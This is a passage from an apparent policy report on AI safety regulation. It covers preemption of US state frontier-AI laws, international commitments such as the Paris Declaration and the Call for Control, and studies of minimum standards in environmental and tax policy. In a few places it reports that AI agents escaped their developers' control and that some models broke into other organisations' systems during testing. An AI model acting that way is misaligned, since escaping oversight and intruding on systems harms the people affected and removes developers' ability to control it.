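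In the wording on state laws, "new" obligations could also mean either those that a state adopts after the federal law or any that the federal law does not contain. The summary indicates that the sponsors were targeting the three existing state laws. The text names disclosure, auditing and reporting, but not decisions to release a model. A state could therefore argue that it may still forbid the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as New York's original bill did, even though it could not require an extra report about one. Developers would probably reply that the federal power to suspend models rules out such a ban.

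#### The autumn bills

In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in court. Citing a Reuters report, Stan (2026) wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would override state AI laws, but that no text was public.

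On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By early December the outline had become a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to have a licence to release an advanced model.

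None of these three bills would preempt stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Incidents over the summer in which AI agents escaped their developers' control had probably made both parties more willing to regulate.

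None of the bills is law, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Preemption had also made the original compromise possible. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept it, and in return he supported much stronger federal duties than the 2025 moratorium had offered. If supporters of stricter rules no longer offer preemption, they may need another concession to win enough Republican votes.

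### The White House's Joint Commitment

The administration has meanwhile acted without new legislation. In June 2026 it used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. It also set up a voluntary programme for testing models before release.

In September the White House and several leading developers released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary document that sets out a path towards a self-regulation standard. Because it is voluntary, it adds no enforceable duty to the state laws and cannot displace them. It may still lead developers across the country to adopt a common practice, including on matters that most states have not regulated.

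Outside auditing could become one such practice. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Illinois is the only state that requires an outside audit. If developers meet the deadline, audits will spread before any federal statute requires them. However, a company that hires a lenient auditor or later stops cooperating may not have broken any law.

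Voluntary commitments can also make legislation look less urgent. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), a coalition of AI safety, consumer and family groups accepted that recent commitments were "a step forward" but said they go only as far as companies allow. The coalition wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

### The case for one rule

Supporters of a single national rule emphasise clarity and innovation. Obernolte promised "clear rules of the road" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Frazier warned a House subcommittee in 2025 that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development and deprive Americans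 of its benefits. The December 2025 order included a related argument that 50 sets of rules would be hardest on start-ups, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*.

The argument about start-ups is weak for frontier safety laws, because few start-ups train models with more than 10^26 operations or earn $500 million a year. The companies that do can afford to comply with three similar laws. Hayden, in *New IFS Report on State AI Laws*, also disputes that state AI laws in general form a "dire 'patchwork'" and finds a growing consensus among them. The objection would be stronger if states made conflicting demands about how to train the same model. A developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state, so a single state could in effect decide for the whole country, including people who cannot vote there.

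Bullock makes a better argument for federal action, which is that Washington has far more expertise and legal authority than any state. A federal agency could write detailed rules for auditors, set minimum quality standards for safety frameworks and draw on classified information about threats. But this is a reason to have a federal law, and a federal floor would build the same expertise without displacing state laws.

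### The case for a floor

In its letter, the coalition asked Congress to set "a strong floor" and not to eliminate strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". Carson argued that state lawmakers had protected people from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled, and that a federal ceiling would stop them from responding to new harms.

The short history of frontier AI laws supports Carson. The moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025 would have obstructed all three state laws, which governors signed over the following year. Federal drafters then borrowed from those laws, and Bullock finds that parts of the June draft copied California's almost word for word. CSIS similarly argues that state experiments should inform federal law, not be treated as an obstacle to it. But states do not always use their freedom to go further. New York gave up several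 stricter duties even though no federal law required it to.

A ceiling would also make safety depend heavily on one department's willingness to act. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. The June draft and the July bill addressed part of this by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, which Trahan's office called "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers". A state could then sue a developer that broke a federal rule even if the federal government did not, but it could not strengthen a federal rule that was too weak.

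## International commitments on frontier AI from 2023 to 2026

Outside the European Union, no international agreement sets binding safety duties specifically for developers of frontier models. Since 2023, governments and developers have signed voluntary declarations, along with one treaty on AI and human rights. If the law of the least ambitious program applies to these texts, they should get weaker as more powerful parties join. The treaty is the best test because it went through several drafts and the main objections to them are known.

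### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. In May 2024 it adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations.

An early draft of the convention covered AI systems developed or used by public bodies or private companies. The United States wanted the convention to bind only public bodies unless a government chose to extend it to companies, and countries including Britain and Canada supported this. The European Commission wanted to keep companies in. Under the final Article 3, a party must apply the convention's rules to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it must address the risks in a way that fits the convention's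 purpose, and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's rules or by taking "other appropriate measures".

If a government agency uses AI to decide who gets a disability benefit, the convention requires it to give people enough information to challenge a decision that seriously affects their rights. A country can demand the same of a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan, or it can try to meet its duty with something milder, such as guidance for the industry.

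Here a powerful party, the United States, clearly helped to lower a common standard, since its objection is known and the final text is weaker than an earlier draft. But the United States did not get everything it asked for, because no party may ignore private companies altogether.

The other negotiators accepted the looser duty largely to keep the United States in, and the United States signed the convention when it opened in September 2024. It has not ratified, and the administration that took office four months later opposes global AI governance. The convention takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. A year after opening, it had more than a dozen signatures and no ratifications. The concession therefore weakened the text without binding the United States, which had asked for it.

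Article 22, titled "Wider protection", is a savings clause under which nothing in the convention limits a party's freedom to protect people more than the convention requires. Norway could therefore apply every rule to private companies whatever the United States does. But the clause removes only limits the convention itself might create. It would not let France go beyond the EU's AI Act or protect a country from a trade complaint. The convention also has large gaps for frontier AI. Parties need not apply it to national security, and it mostly exempts research on systems not yet available for use.

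### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first AI safety summit took place at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration. They agreed that understanding and managing the risks of the most advanced models required international cooperation (Perspektif, *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı*, 2026). The declaration did not commit them to any particular safety measure.

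At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks. China attended but did not sign. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* found that the statement lacked specifics. For instance, the statement's criteria for assessing a model's risks "may include" the model's capabilities and safeguards.

Companies promised more than governments did. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

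Powerful parties can therefore accept a demanding text, at least when they still decide what it means. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, and nobody can fine it for misjudging. Only about a dozen of the 20 companies had published a framework by March 2025, a month after the deadline. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own earlier promise to stop training more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It did so partly because its competitors were not stopping.

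Even so, legislators in three American states and the drafters of the EU's code of practice later adopted the idea of a safety framework. It is hard to say how much the Seoul summit influenced them, because the leading companies had begun writing frameworks before it.

The February 2025 summit in Paris focused less on severe risks than earlier summits had. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security, so its objection was partly that the text was too weak.

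In February 2026, about 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi. It dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI, and its measures were voluntary. Several developers separately promised to share data on how people use their models and to test those models in more languages, but neither promise limits what a developer may build or release.

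### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

After AI agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026, governments turned their attention back to severe risks. On 21 September, during the UN General Assembly, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), led by Norway and Finland. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), which lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Neither text is legally binding.

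| Subject | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Mandatory | No explicit requirement |
| Independent evaluation | Part of every company's safety protocol, with "sufficient access" for evaluators | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutting a model down | Only a general principle of human control | Developers set up mechanisms to do so, including during training and internal use |
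| Serious incidents | Governments share reports | Governments and companies share reports, including early warning signs |
| Evaluation results | Not mentioned | Signatories publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format |
| Whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Governments offer confidential channels |
| International body | UN members explore creating one that can set standards and enable verification | Not mentioned, though signatories may explore a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents |

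The Paris text is clearly weaker on independent evaluation. It includes the phrase "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the same sentence then adds that support for evaluators should be "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that now gives outside evaluators three days with a new model could point out that this is its existing practice, whereas under the Call it would have to argue that three days is enough to assess the risks.

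Another, firmer passage of the Paris Declaration commits all the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. How much this requires depends on national law. A developer in the EU has to comply with the AI Act, while one in a country without safety standards has nothing to comply with. The declaration supports the minimum standards countries already have but does not create a common one.

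The Paris text is stronger than the Call on shutting models down, and it covers models that a company is still training or uses only internally, which the Call largely misses. Testing before release does little about such models, and the OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into other organisations' systems did so during testing. The shutdown promise extends only to operations within the developer's control, so it cannot cover copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. The declaration acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, but developers promise no particular measure against this.

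The passages on incidents are more detailed than the Call's but often tentative. The signatories commit in general terms to information sharing and early warning, but on specifics they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

### Who signed and who stayed away

Perspektif counted 26 countries backing the Call by 25 September. France had joined two days earlier, but the United States, China, Britain, Italy and Poland were not among them. India and Japan had not signed by 22 September, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). By early November the number had grown to about 30, according to *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026).

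The governments on the Dutch ministry's list for the Paris Declaration are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Amazon, xAI and all Chinese developers are also absent from the Dutch list.

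| Text | United States | China | Most specific safety commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Cooperate on understanding and managing risks |
| Seoul statement by governments, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Work on thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris summit, 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Little on severe risks |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Voluntary cooperation |
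| Call for Control, 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Mandatory testing before release |
| Paris Declaration, 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Mechanisms to shut models down |

The texts that both powers accepted are among the vaguest, and neither power accepted the two most specific ones. Britain and Japan also fit the pattern, since they stayed out of the Call at its launch but signed the Paris Declaration, which is softer on testing. But the United States refused the February 2025 statement even though it was vague, and Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore signed the Call but are not on the Paris list. A text's demands are evidently only one factor in who signs it. Invitations matter too, and only about 50 people took part in the Paris discussions.

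The two autumn texts also had different purposes. In the Call, governments asked companies to accept testing, which required little of the governments themselves. In Paris, companies made promises about their own conduct, so they had more reason to insist on qualifications. A qualified promise from OpenAI may still change its conduct more than an unqualified request from governments. The differences between the texts are therefore consistent with dilution by powerful parties, but without a record of the drafts they do not prove it.

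By contrast, a comparison of two versions of the Paris call for AI safety and security suggests that the text did not get weaker when two large economies, Britain and Japan, joined. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) appears to be the earlier version, with six governments and ten companies. It calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The version that Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone also signed adds "verification" to this list, and the Japanese developer Sakana AI is no longer among the signatories. This is weak evidence, because the addition is a single word in an introductory paragraph.

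### Singapore's framework convention

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that governments should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) explains that such a treaty could set out basic principles and create institutions, as the UN's climate convention does. Balakrishnan thought it was too late to halt AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He wanted rigorous testing before release, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and possibly a technical body modelled on the UN agencies for telecommunications and nuclear energy. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common international legal framework.

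A framework convention lets reluctant countries join on easy terms and leaves the harder duties for later agreements. The Montreal Protocol grew out of such a treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, which required no cuts in CFCs, so a weak first text is not necessarily a bad sign. But the ozone parties later added binding schedules, regular reviews and trade restrictions, whereas Balakrishnan's proposal does not yet include a way for members to tighten an AI convention.

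Delegates from 170 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, propose that the UN develop a common reference baseline for safety from existing texts, including the Seoul commitments. They argue that a shared understanding of "current regulatory floors" would help each country decide what to add. This could be useful to governments with little expertise. But a baseline that only collects what developers have already promised would not raise protection in the countries where the leading developers are based. The article also calls for independent tests against agreed thresholds before release, which would raise protection there.

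### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September 2026 that he would use the presidency to seek a global AI agreement, with Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He repeated the plan before a parliamentary committee on 30 November and warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes Britain's AI Security Institute, which finds "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

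The proposed "Manchester Compact", named after the city where the leaders will meet, would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). These subjects overlap heavily with the Paris Declaration's, which Britain has already signed. Bringing in governments that haven't signed the declaration will be harder. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which retells a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

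The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a text or insist on a softer one. Britain could instead seek an agreement among willing countries, but if the United States and China stayed out, it would lack the governments with the most direct authority over the leading developers.

The plan could also delay stricter rules at home. The British government will seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, even though some members of parliament want stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain would be waiting as New Zealand did over plain cigarette packs, except that no standard has been agreed yet, so the negotiations alone may delay national rules. The government may have other reasons to wait, such as fear of driving AI companies away,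 and it could still legislate if the talks fail.

### The Dumfries House Principles

A few days after Burnham's warning, several leading developers agreed to ten principles that grew out of a meeting King Charles III had hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises policy conferences, drafted the text during two months of talks. The developers agreed to make AI "safe, honest and transparent by design", keep humans in control and protect the environment. Other principles concern prudence, fairness and human dignity.

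Google signed these principles but not the Paris Declaration. The principles seem easier to accept, because almost any developer can call its models safe by design, whereas it is fairly easy to check whether a company can shut down a training run. However, Google has not made public its reasons for not signing the Declaration, and it had accepted the fairly specific Seoul commitments. It is also unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Like the White House's Joint Commitment, they rely mainly on companies' concern for their reputation.

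### What the United States and China want

The American government has been the clearest opponent of global rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that bureaucracy and centralised control would keep people from benefiting from the technology. The United States still endorsed that summit's declaration, presumably because it required so little. Bessent's part in the Paris talks and early efforts to set up a dialogue with China, which Garekar mentions, show that the administration will discuss the risks, but it has not yet accepted an international standard for dealing with them.

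China officially supports global governance of AI, and in July 2025 it published an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. It wants the UN to be the main forum and argues that developing countries should share in the technology. Its proposals are more specific about sharing AI than about what a developer must do before releasing a model. Balakrishnan doubts that China will slow down. In a conversation at the Asia Society reported by Garekar, he said that China had missed the industrial revolution, had suffered more than a century of humiliation as a result, and had "absolutely no intention of missing it again".

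China and the United States would therefore resist different parts of an agreement. China might support an international body that the United States would oppose. Washington might more readily accept a testing rule that each country enforced itself, but other countries would then have to trust Chinese and American officials to apply the rule to their own companies.

### Too weak, or a mistake altogether

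Safety groups mostly welcomed the autumn texts but found them too weak. The French group CeSIA said the Paris Declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc noted that it contained no shared limits on risk. Both the Seoul commitments and the Paris Declaration therefore allow one company to release a model that another would consider too dangerous. Campaigners had asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, but neither text contains any. In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks, welcomed the calls at the UN for pacing and coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions.

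These critics are right about what the texts lack. But the Seoul commitments also had no penalties, and legislators later turned one of their main ideas into law. The Paris promises on shutdown mechanisms and whistleblowers could also become law if legislators take them up before developers lose interest.

Those who reject global rules make a different objection, that large companies could use any standard to their own advantage. Vance argued in Paris in 2025 that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Heavy testing duties could protect companies that can afford them from smaller rivals. But the signatures from November 2026 don't fit this argument well. Google and Meta, two of the largest companies in the field, did not sign, while small developers such as Black Forest Labs and Synthesia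 did.

Kratsios's objection to centralised control applies best to a global regulator with power over companies. The Call comes closest to proposing one, but it asks UN members only to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The Paris Declaration leaves oversight to national authorities. A government could reject a world AI agency and still agree with others on the tests its own regulators would require. Balakrishnan compared such rules to the brakes and traffic lights that let people drive a powerful car quickly without crashing.

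## Studies across many countries: what happens above the floor

Most of the treaties and laws described so far are well known, and well-known cases are often extreme. People write about the Montreal Protocol because it succeeded and about Basel II because a financial crisis followed. Some researchers have tracked dozens of rules, including obscure ones, across many countries, and their results are a better guide to what usually happens once governments agree on a minimum.

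### Forty environmental policies in 24 countries

In *Environmental Policy Convergence* (2008), Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer tracked 40 environmental policies in 21 European countries, the United States, Japan and Mexico. The policies ranged from limits on lead in petrol to recycling targets. Experts in each country reported which policies existed in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000 and which instruments the government used. For 21 of the policies they also gave the exact limit, target or tax rate.

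On average, each policy existed in 11 percent of the countries in 1970, 26 percent in 1980, 46 percent in 1990 and 78 percent in 2000. Denmark went from having one of the 40 policies to having 39. The United States went from four to 17, the lowest total in the group.

To measure how similar the countries became, the study compared all 276 pairs of them. A pair scored a point for each policy and each instrument that both countries had, and a fraction of a point for each numerical limit, depending on how close the two limits were. The average pair scored 4 percent of the possible points in 1970 and 56 percent in 2000. On numerical limits alone, it scored only 33 percent in 2000, so governments had come to agree much more on what to regulate than on how strictly.

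Countries could also have become similar by all adopting lax rules. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2009), in *Is There Convergence of National Environmental Policies?*, therefore recorded every change in 17 of the numerical limits from 1970 to 2005. Of 918 changes, 865 made the rules stricter and 53 made them laxer. The first figure is slightly inflated, because a country's first limit counted as stricter whatever its level. The second also overstates how much governments loosened their rules. Sixteen of the 53 changes came from a new way of testing car exhaust, and many of the others came from Mexico and Eastern Europe, where governments replaced very strict but never enforced limits with realistic ones.

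The average limits show how far standards moved. Lower numbers are stricter.

| Average among countries with a limit | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide from cars (grams per km) | 38.65 | 30.81 | 7.31 | 2.80 |
| Lead in petrol (grams per litre) | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Copper in industrial waste water (mg per litre) | 12.60 | 5.92 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Noise at work (decibels) | 75.0 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 86.0 |
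| Coliform bacteria in bathing water | 1,000 | 4,420 | 6,616 | 7,556 |

The last two rows seem to show standards falling, and Holzinger and colleagues suggest that bathing water may be a real race to the bottom. But these averages leave out countries with no limit. Five of the 24 countries had a policy on bacteria in bathing water in 1970, and 22 had one in 2000. If countries that adopted limits later started with laxer ones than the early adopters, the average would have worsened even if no country had relaxed its rules and more swimmers were protected.

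The 1980s are the best period for testing whether countries lower their standards to a common minimum. Binding international rules covered 24 of the study's 89 items in 1980 and 36 in 1990, and most of these rules were minimum standards. The data show no strict country relaxing its limits to match, since all 238 changes in that decade made the rules stricter. The data cannot show whether some governments wanted stricter rules but settled for the minimum.

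### International agreements and competition for trade

This convergence may have happened because international agreements required countries to adopt similar rules, or because countries matched one another's rules to protect their industries. If the second explanation is right, countries that trade heavily with each other should have converged most.

Holzinger and colleagues tested both explanations by estimating how many percentage points each factor added to the similarity of a pair of countries over a decade, allowing for differences in income, culture, energy use and other conditions. For comparison, the average pair gained 27 points in the 1990s.

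| Factor | Estimated effect over a decade |
|---|---|
| Both countries in the EU | 3.0 points, though the evidence is fairly weak |
| Joining the same other international agreements | About 4 points for a typical difference between pairs |
| Contact through international organisations | About 3.6 points for a typical difference between pairs |
| Trade between the two countries | No clear effect |

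Shared EU membership added 7.7 points among policies with a binding international rule and had no clear effect among the rest. This difference makes the EU result more convincing, because it is what one would expect if the law itself was causing the change.

Governments also copied one another when they had no obligation to. No binding international rule covered heavy metals in industrial waste water, yet limits on them became stricter and more similar. Hungary, for example, copied Germany's limits. A minimum standard may therefore matter partly because the officials who negotiate it keep meeting and learning what other countries do.

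*'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, a later study of the same 17 limits by Holzinger and Sommerer, looked at how often countries tightened their rules. Their estimate implies that EU members did so about 39 percent more often than comparable non-members. Openness to trade and foreign investment made no clear difference. Low trade barriers were weakly linked to stricter product standards, which fits David Vogel's account of how markets with strict rules pushed up standards for cars.

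Competition may still have threatened these standards. Holzinger and Sommerer suggest that governments and companies saw the danger and asked the EU for a common rule, which protects firms from cheaper competitors much as a cartel does. The timing is consistent with this. Nine of the 24 countries limited sulphur dioxide from large power plants in 1983, and 14 did in 1987, a year before the EU did. But the EU might have acted for other reasons, such as pollution drifting across borders, and the data cannot separate these motives.

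The results may not apply to other fields either. Environmental policy barely existed in 1970, so standards had little room to fall, and most of the countries studied were rich. The studies also measured laws, not what factories did. Holzinger and colleagues warn that a race to the bottom could happen in enforcement, where a government can help its industry without damaging its reputation.

### How often countries exceed the minimum

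A rising average does not show how many countries exceed a minimum they have agreed to. Business groups in the EU have long complained that governments do this too often, a practice the groups call gold-plating. *Gold-plating and double banking* (Voermans 2008) compares Dutch and British attempts to check whether the complaint was justified.

The Dutch government collected 119 reports of national rules that supposedly went beyond EU law. Officials dismissed 42 of them at once, and researchers studied the other 77. They found 18 clear cases and 11 debatable ones, so at most a quarter of the reports were correct. In one of the clear cases, the Netherlands had applied EU limits on truck drivers' hours to much lighter vehicles than the EU required.

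In Britain, a review led by Lord Davidson received 160 written responses and found no compelling evidence of systematic gold-plating. Many respondents were complaining about the EU rules themselves. Britain did exceed some minimums. For instance, it tested older cars for safety every year, while EU law required a test only every two years. The review recommended moving to the EU minimum, even though annual tests presumably catch some dangerous cars earlier.

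These numbers show that businesses exaggerated, but they don't measure how often the two governments gold-plated directives, because nobody counted the directives they had transposed without exceeding them. Some cases may also be missing, since companies are unlikely to report a stricter rule that costs them nothing.

Avosetta, a network of environmental lawyers, surveyed its members after noticing signs that governments made "very little use" of their right to exceed EU environmental standards. Jan Jans, Lorenzo Squintani and several colleagues discussed this practice, known as gold-plating, in a 2009 article. Aragão writes in *Portuguese report for the Monção meeting* that ministry staff had no record of Portugal's government ever using the right. Finland had no policy against gold-plating, and its report to Avosetta describes some Finnish law as stricter because it covers more activities.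 This evidence is testimony from a few experts rather than a count, but the experts would have liked to find more examples of stricter rules.

Some governments stay at the minimum partly because they have told their own officials not to exceed it. Under Dutch drafting guidelines, quoted by Voermans, a law implementing an EU rule should contain nothing beyond what is necessary. This restriction is a milder version of the American state laws that stop agencies from exceeding federal water rules.

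Pressure on governments not to exceed minimum standards may be growing. The European Commission's *Survey for Stakeholders on Gold Plating* (2026) asks businesses and others to identify national rules that add burdens "without necessarily infringing EU law". Its examples include higher standards, wider scope and frequent inspections. A companion survey by the European Commission (2026) puts similar questions to governments. Asking about burdens is reasonable, but when a government uses its legal right to protect people better, its rule may now be listed for removal.

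Counting extra provisions also misses much of what governments do with a minimum. Thomann (2015) studied how four member states wrote EU rules on veterinary drugs into their own law and found that each adapted them in its own style, which she calls "customization". For example, one country might require vets to keep more detailed records without making the drugs any safer for people who eat the meat, while another might add a single sentence that bans a dangerous use. A count would rank the first country higher, although the second protects people more.

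The two kinds of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Governments adopted many environmental policies that no binding international rule required, and by 2000 such a policy was in place in 70 percent of the countries on average. But lawyers report that governments rarely exceed a common standard where one exists. The standard may already give most governments what they want, or it may give them an excuse not to go further. Neither the counts nor the regressions show which explanation is right.

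### What economic models predict

Uri Ronnen's 1991 model shows how a minimum standard can lead even a firm already above it to improve its product. In the model, two firms each choose their product's quality, at a fixed cost such as the cost of design, and then set their price. A minimum standard forces the firm with the worse product to improve it. Because more similar products would push both firms into a price war, the other firm improves its own product to stay ahead. Customers get better products for their money and more people buy, while the leading firm earns less.

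In Tommaso Valletti's 2000 model, the firms instead decide how much to produce and let the market set the price, as they might if they had to build factories well in advance. Prices then fall less when the products become more alike. Customers gain less than the leading firm loses, and a mild minimum makes society as a whole worse off. Whether such a standard does good therefore depends on whether firms compete mainly on price or on quantity, which a regulator may not know.

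In 1993, Ravi Kanbur and Michael Keen asked a similar question about taxes. Suppose a large country has 100 shoppers and its small neighbour has 25, and each shopper buys one bottle of whisky. For each euro of difference between the two countries' taxes, one in twelve shoppers from the higher-tax country buys across the border. Each government chooses the tax that raises the most revenue, given the other's choice.

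| Common rule | Tax in the large country (€) | Tax in the small country (€) | Revenue of the large country (€) | Revenue of the small country (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 6 | 675 | 300 |
| At least €8 | 10 | 8 | 833 | 333 |
| Exactly €8 | 8 | 8 | 800 | 200 |

Without a common rule, the small country undercuts its neighbour, because it can gain many foreign shoppers and has few of its own to tax. A minimum of €8 limits the undercutting, so the large country loses fewer shoppers and can raise its tax to €10, and both governments collect more. But if both must charge exactly €8, the small country loses all its foreign shoppers and a third of its revenue. Kanbur and Keen found this pattern for any common rate between the two original ones. A small low-tax country therefore has good reason to accept minimum harmonisation but resist maximum harmonisation.

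This result assumes that the two governments choose at the same time. Kai Konrad showed in 2009 that a minimum can lower taxes if one country commits to its rate first, even when every country already charges more than the minimum. In the whisky example, a large country that moves first and faces no minimum will charge €13.50, and the small one will respond with €8.25. A minimum of €8 is below both taxes, but it lets the large country drop to about €8.20 without being badly undercut. The small country then gives up on foreign shoppers and charges its own residents about €10.10. In Konrad's model, which concerns taxes on capital, such a minimum can reduce the rate in every country.

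Real governments partly fit both assumptions. They watch one another and can respond to a tax change, but a large country's budget may fix its rate for years. The models are therefore most useful as a guide to what to look for when a minimum comes into force.

### The global minimum tax

Taxes on company profits are a hard test for minimum standards because competition between countries has lowered them. Holzinger and Sommerer accept this, although they found no race to the bottom in environmental law. The average statutory rate in the countries tracked by the OECD fell from 28 percent in 2000 to about 21 percent in 2021.

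In April 2021 the Biden administration proposed a minimum tax of 21 percent on American companies' foreign profits and urged other governments to adopt a strong minimum. In May the US Treasury told negotiators that it would accept "at least 15 percent". The G7, a group of seven large economies, endorsed that wording in June, and 130 countries and territories did so in July. Ireland, which taxed company profits at 12.5 percent, refused to sign because "at least" might allow later increases. Negotiators dropped "at least", Ireland joined, and in October 136 countries and territories agreed on 15 percent.

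The minimum rate fell by more than a quarter from the American opening position but was still higher than Ireland's rate, Hungary's 9 percent and the zero rate in several tax havens. These governments had a reason to accept it. If a large multinational pays only 9 percent in one country, another country may collect the missing 6 points, so the low-tax country gives up revenue without saving the company any money. Ireland's concern about the wording was also well founded, because a minimum that members expect to raise is worth more to high-tax countries.

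The average statutory rate has stayed at about 21 percent since then, and countries have not rushed to cut their rates to 15 percent. Britain raised its main rate from 19 to 25 percent in 2023, although it had announced the increase before the agreement. Ireland now taxes large multinationals at 15 percent and other companies at 12.5 percent, and Bermuda introduced a 15 percent tax on large multinationals in 2025. Portugal has begun a series of cuts from 21 percent to a planned 17 percent in 2028. Germany will reduce its federal rate starting in 2028, but local taxes will keep the total far above the minimum.

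This is mild evidence that the minimum has not become a ceiling. It does not confirm Kanbur and Keen's prediction that countries above the minimum will raise their rates. The long decline in rates had also already slowed before 2021. Most countries that apply the minimum started in 2024 or later, so its full effect may take years to appear. Governments can also compete through subsidies or tax credits without changing the statutory rate.

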